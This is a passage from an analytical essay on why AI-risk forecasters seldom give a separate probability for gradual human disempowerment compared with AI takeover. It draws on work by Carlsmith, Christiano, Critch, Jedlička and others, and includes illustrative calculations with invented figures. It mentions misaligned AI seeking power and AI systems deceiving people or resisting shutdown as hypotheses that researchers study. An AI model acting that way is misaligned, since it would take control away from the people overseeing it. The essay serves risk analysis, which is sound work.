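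When the same researcher argued that the world is robust, Christiano replied that it seemed fairly robust against extinction but not against "takeover or other failures", where no outside feedback keeps things on track. The researcher agreed. Robustness is therefore a much stronger argument against Critch's estimate, which counts only outcomes where everyone dies, than against a future in which people survive without influence.

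Takeover estimates also rely on guesswork. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith divides the argument for an AI takeover into six premises, including that advanced AI agents become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that some misaligned ones seek power. He assigns "rough subjective credences" to the premises and arrives at about 5 per cent by 2070, which he had raised by May 2022. The steps make it easier to see where someone disagrees, but each probability is still a judgement. Anyone who publishes such a figure can't dismiss an estimate for uncontrolled outcomes merely because it would be a guess.

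Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent on this point, since they reject all such figures as a basis for public policy. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to forecasts in academic work or private decisions, so their argument isn't a reason for a researcher to leave uncontrolled outcomes out of a paper.

The same standard may give different results for the two kinds of estimate. A takeover is easier to define and date, and researchers can test whether current AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown. But history may be a better guide to slow outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the Industrial Revolution as a precedent because it offers no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, though it does offer some about what happens to workers when machines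 replace them.

### Missing parts of the mechanism

A forecaster might also decline to give a number because nobody has explained well enough how the outcome would happen. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this criticism of the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. For example, workers who lose their jobs have less power to prevent the next round of job losses, but they might also strike or elect a government that slows automation.

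Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects people who depend on the AI industry for their living to defend it.

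Beliefs about AI could change the outcome before the technology does. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks a prediction can also prevent what it predicts, if people who expect to lose control react strongly enough to keep it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the reaction to expected AI becomes powerful enough to redirect its development.

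He also doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", which would happen only if the pressure overcame all these differences.

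The effect on a probability can be large. Suppose that the United States, China and Europe each have a 50 per cent chance of losing control for good, and that humanity loses control only if all three do. If the three outcomes are independent, the probability is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If competition ties the three so closely that they all keep control or all lose it, the probability is 50 per cent. An estimator who can't decide between these two assumptions is uncertain by a factor of four before considering anything else.

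Part of the criticism goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how states restrain companies and how public opinion restrains states, but they expect AI to weaken those restraints and automated security forces to make a revolt much harder. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen its targets. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

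Jedlička's argument is a good reason to lower an estimate that ignored resistance and to make it less precise, but a weaker reason to give no estimate. He calls the smooth scenarios unlikely, which is a judgement of probability without a figure, and says that his framework is not a complete predictive model.

### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson, who doubts that this is a separate risk, also thinks people can leave most of the work until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop it, and the AI systems or people behind it will resist. People would have years to study a slow loss of influence as it happened, and better AI to help them. If everyone was losing power, even the most powerful people would have a strong reason to act.

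Zvi Mowshowitz accepts part of this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks asking a well-aligned AI for a solution "could work", and prefers that to asking a poorly aligned AI to solve alignment. But he does not want it as the main plan, because people may take irreversible steps first. For instance, if a company lets everyone download a very capable model, no government can recall all the copies. Other measures may need years of preparation.

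Mowshowitz also quotes a researcher who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but thought extinction was 10 to 20 years away. On that view, people could have a decade or more of fairly normal life after their last good chance to act. They would see the damage gradually, as Davidson expects, but too late for the warning to help.

The ability to notice the problem and respond might also be the first thing people lose, as in a disempowerment spiral. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that this has already begun. Rose Hadshar has a similar worry about power concentration, and in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* she suggests that the loss of this ability may become irreversible early on, and that people who lose it will probably lose everything else too. She found surprisingly little analysis of how that would happen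 in practice, so this reply to Davidson has the kind of gap Jedlička complains about.

The case for waiting also depends on an unstated probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slow loss of control has a 40 per cent chance of beginning. If people who respond late succeed 95 per cent of the time, the risk that remains is

0.40 × 0.05 = 2%.

If late responses succeed 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 16 per cent. Someone who recommends waiting presumably believes it is closer to the first figure, and could say so. Estimating the chance that a late response works takes an afternoon, so there is little reason to put it off, even for someone who wants to postpone the work.

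### What happens to a danger without a number

Critch began working on the control of AI in 2012. By about 2016, long before he published his estimate, he had concluded that people would neglect "multipolar" risks, which involve many powerful parties, even more than risks from a single AI system. He thought multipolar risks were "harder to operationalize", meaning harder to turn into something definite that people can measure and work on. In 2024 he wrote that the danger of losing control of an early AGI had become much more imminent but also much less neglected. He was spending a day or a day and a half a week on that danger and more of his effort on what might follow.

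Forecasters have had trouble writing questions about control, which fits this explanation. But Critch was explaining why people pay too little attention to these risks, which is a broader matter than why they give no probability. A danger can be large even if nobody knows how to measure it, though any number someone gives for it will be less reliable.

Leaving out a probability could affect how funders divide their money. A foundation might split 10 million dollars among three dangers in proportion to their probabilities. If it has estimates of 20 per cent for AI takeover and 10 per cent for a human power grab, but none for an uncontrolled outcome, the third danger gets no money. With an estimate of even 5 per cent, the third danger would get 5/35 of the budget, or about 1.4 million dollars. But most funders also consider whether a problem can be solved and how many people are already working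 on it, and the second consideration may favour a neglected danger.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens of people for many other risks. Its AI examples of the world's most pressing problems are loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI to concentrate power. This uneven attention doesn't show that anyone treated a missing probability as zero, because it could have other causes. Alignment is an older field with more developed research methods, and 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment says it is unclear which measures would work best.

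Giving a number also has risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people tend to trust a risk stated as a number more than one described in words, since most familiar probabilities come from an established method. A rough guess of 5 per cent might attract funding that the evidence doesn't justify, and people who repeat it may not mention that it was a guess.

### Reasons people give and reasons others suspect

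Several people and organisations have explained why they give no separate figure, or no figures at all. 80,000 Hours says it is "very uncertain" how likely the gradual disempowerment scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from the question of whether digital minds matter morally. The moral question affects what counts as a catastrophe, because a future that belongs to AI systems might be a tragedy if they feel nothing, but much less of one if they have good lives.

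Others give practical reasons for leaving out the number. The Forecasting Research Institute could not find a satisfactory test for its broader definitions of catastrophe, and Bales thought that interactions among many AI systems needed a separate paper. The researcher who responded to Christiano's estimates with rival numbers seldom tries to produce explicit probabilities and does not find them very useful.

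In *Varieties of doom*, the writer recalls sometimes giving a p(doom) of 12 per cent in private, although the number didn't correspond to any specific belief. The writer found that doom had many parts, each entangled with the others. Someone in that position can give a total based on a general feeling of danger but can't divide it among those parts. This seems likely to explain many of the single figures on public lists, though it is one person's account.

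Another writer calls the idea of a probability of doom badly misleading, because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. This objection is especially strong for a slow process, which leaves time for many choices. But a forecast can take those choices into account. Christiano said his estimates allowed for people's future efforts to prevent disaster, and Critch asked readers to treat his 85 per cent estimate as something to change if they could.

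None of these stated reasons is that the risk is negligible. But they may be incomplete, and people might suspect at least three other explanations.

The first possible reason is habit. Early writing on AI risk concentrated on a single hostile superintelligence, and later surveys and lists may have kept categories that suited it. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who is sceptical of many arguments about AI doom, thinks selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on. If so, they might also favour familiar kinds of catastrophe over unfamiliar ones. But his opinion doesn't show that habit caused anyone to leave out a number. Much of the pattern could also be explained by how new the subject is, since the phrase "gradual disempowerment" became widely known only in 2025.

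People may also prefer stories with a culprit. A scheming AI or a would-be dictator gives readers someone to fear, while the production web has only companies trying to keep up with their rivals. None of the estimators quoted here mentions such a preference, but they might not notice it in themselves. Researchers could test for it by describing the same loss of control to two groups, with equally strong stated evidence but a plotter in only one version. Higher estimates for that version would support the idea.

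The third possibility is that organisations that finance alignment work prefer dangers that alignment research can solve. Some funders' actions count against a simple version of this. Critch wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he volunteered, was offering grants to businesses that serve human needs, which he regarded as a defence against industrial dehumanization. Under Hadshar's post, a staff member of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, called power concentration a risk equal to or greater than AI takeover and invited people with plans in that area to apply for funding. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which has published a profile of gradual disempowerment. These examples show that money was available for neighbouring subjects, but not what funders privately prefer or whether researchers adjust their estimates to please them.

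The way people use p(doom) may also give them little reason to break it down. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high figure has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety, and *Varieties of doom* complains that anything over 10 per cent now makes someone a "doomer". A single total is enough to show commitment or label someone, without a separate figure for futures that no one controls.

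### Giving less than a full estimate

Someone who thinks a single figure would be too precise could give a range. The table divides one route to an uncontrolled outcome this century into five steps, with invented probabilities. Each probability assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do most human work | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Institutions use it to replace most people | 40% | 60% | 80% |
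| People in general lose effective influence | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Nobody planned this and no single party ends up in control | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss is permanent | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **All five steps** | **0.14%** | **2.9%** | **15%** |

The high result is about a hundred times the low one. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an estimator is unlikely to err in the same direction at every step. Even so, a funder who put the probability of AI takeover at 5 per cent could not tell from the range which danger was greater. The individual steps are more useful. Davidson expects some humans to keep power, so he would presumably choose a low figure for the fourth step, while Kulveit would choose a higher one.

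Software can make this kind of exercise easier. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tree of AI threats in which people set their own probability for each pathway and see how much the result depends on their assumptions. As with any fault tree, users may overlook a route that the designers left out.

Giving a ratio, as Davidson did with his one-to-ten guess, requires no view on how dangerous AI is overall. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, also made a comparison without a number when he called AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios reports. But a fixed ratio makes two estimates rise and fall together, even when they should diverge. If better safety research halved the risk of takeover, the ratio would also halve the estimated risk of an uncontrolled outcome, although the actual risk could rise, as it did in the example of competing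 risks.

Conditional estimates avoid that problem but leave out the probability of the condition. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter gave at least a 95 per cent chance of doom if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. The commenter hesitated to give a firm probability that they would respond effectively, because that meant predicting human behaviour worldwide. For a slow outcome, the response is probably the most important factor.

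The condition can also be unclear. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15 per cent, and thought it would be about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it. He added that "no effort" was hard to define. A company that fixes a model that doesn't follow instructions because customers complain is making some effort, even if nobody there has thought about takeover.

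Another option is to say only whether the risk is high enough to matter. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) that precautions and urgent research are justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. The ten-year limit applies to developing the technology, so a loss of control that took another thirty years could still count. A threshold is easier to defend than an exact probability, but it doesn't help rank the dangers above it. Someone who gives both takeover and uncontrolled outcomes more than a 1 per cent chance still has to decide which one the next researcher should study.

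Verbal rankings can settle that question without numbers. 80,000 Hours calls extreme power concentration "among the most pressing issues in the world", while its profile of gradual disempowerment says only that the problem is potentially very important. That difference is clear enough to guide someone choosing a career. But it doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours considers gradual disempowerment less likely, less harmful or harder to prevent, and verbal ratings can't be added together.

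A ranking is more informative with a total. In another online discussion, a participant put the chance of doom at roughly 20 to 30 per cent and thought most of it came from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depends on humans. That implies a probability of at least 10 to 15 per cent for these causes. This is close to a probability for an outcome that leaves no one in control, although some of those futures might still end with one group of AI systems in charge.
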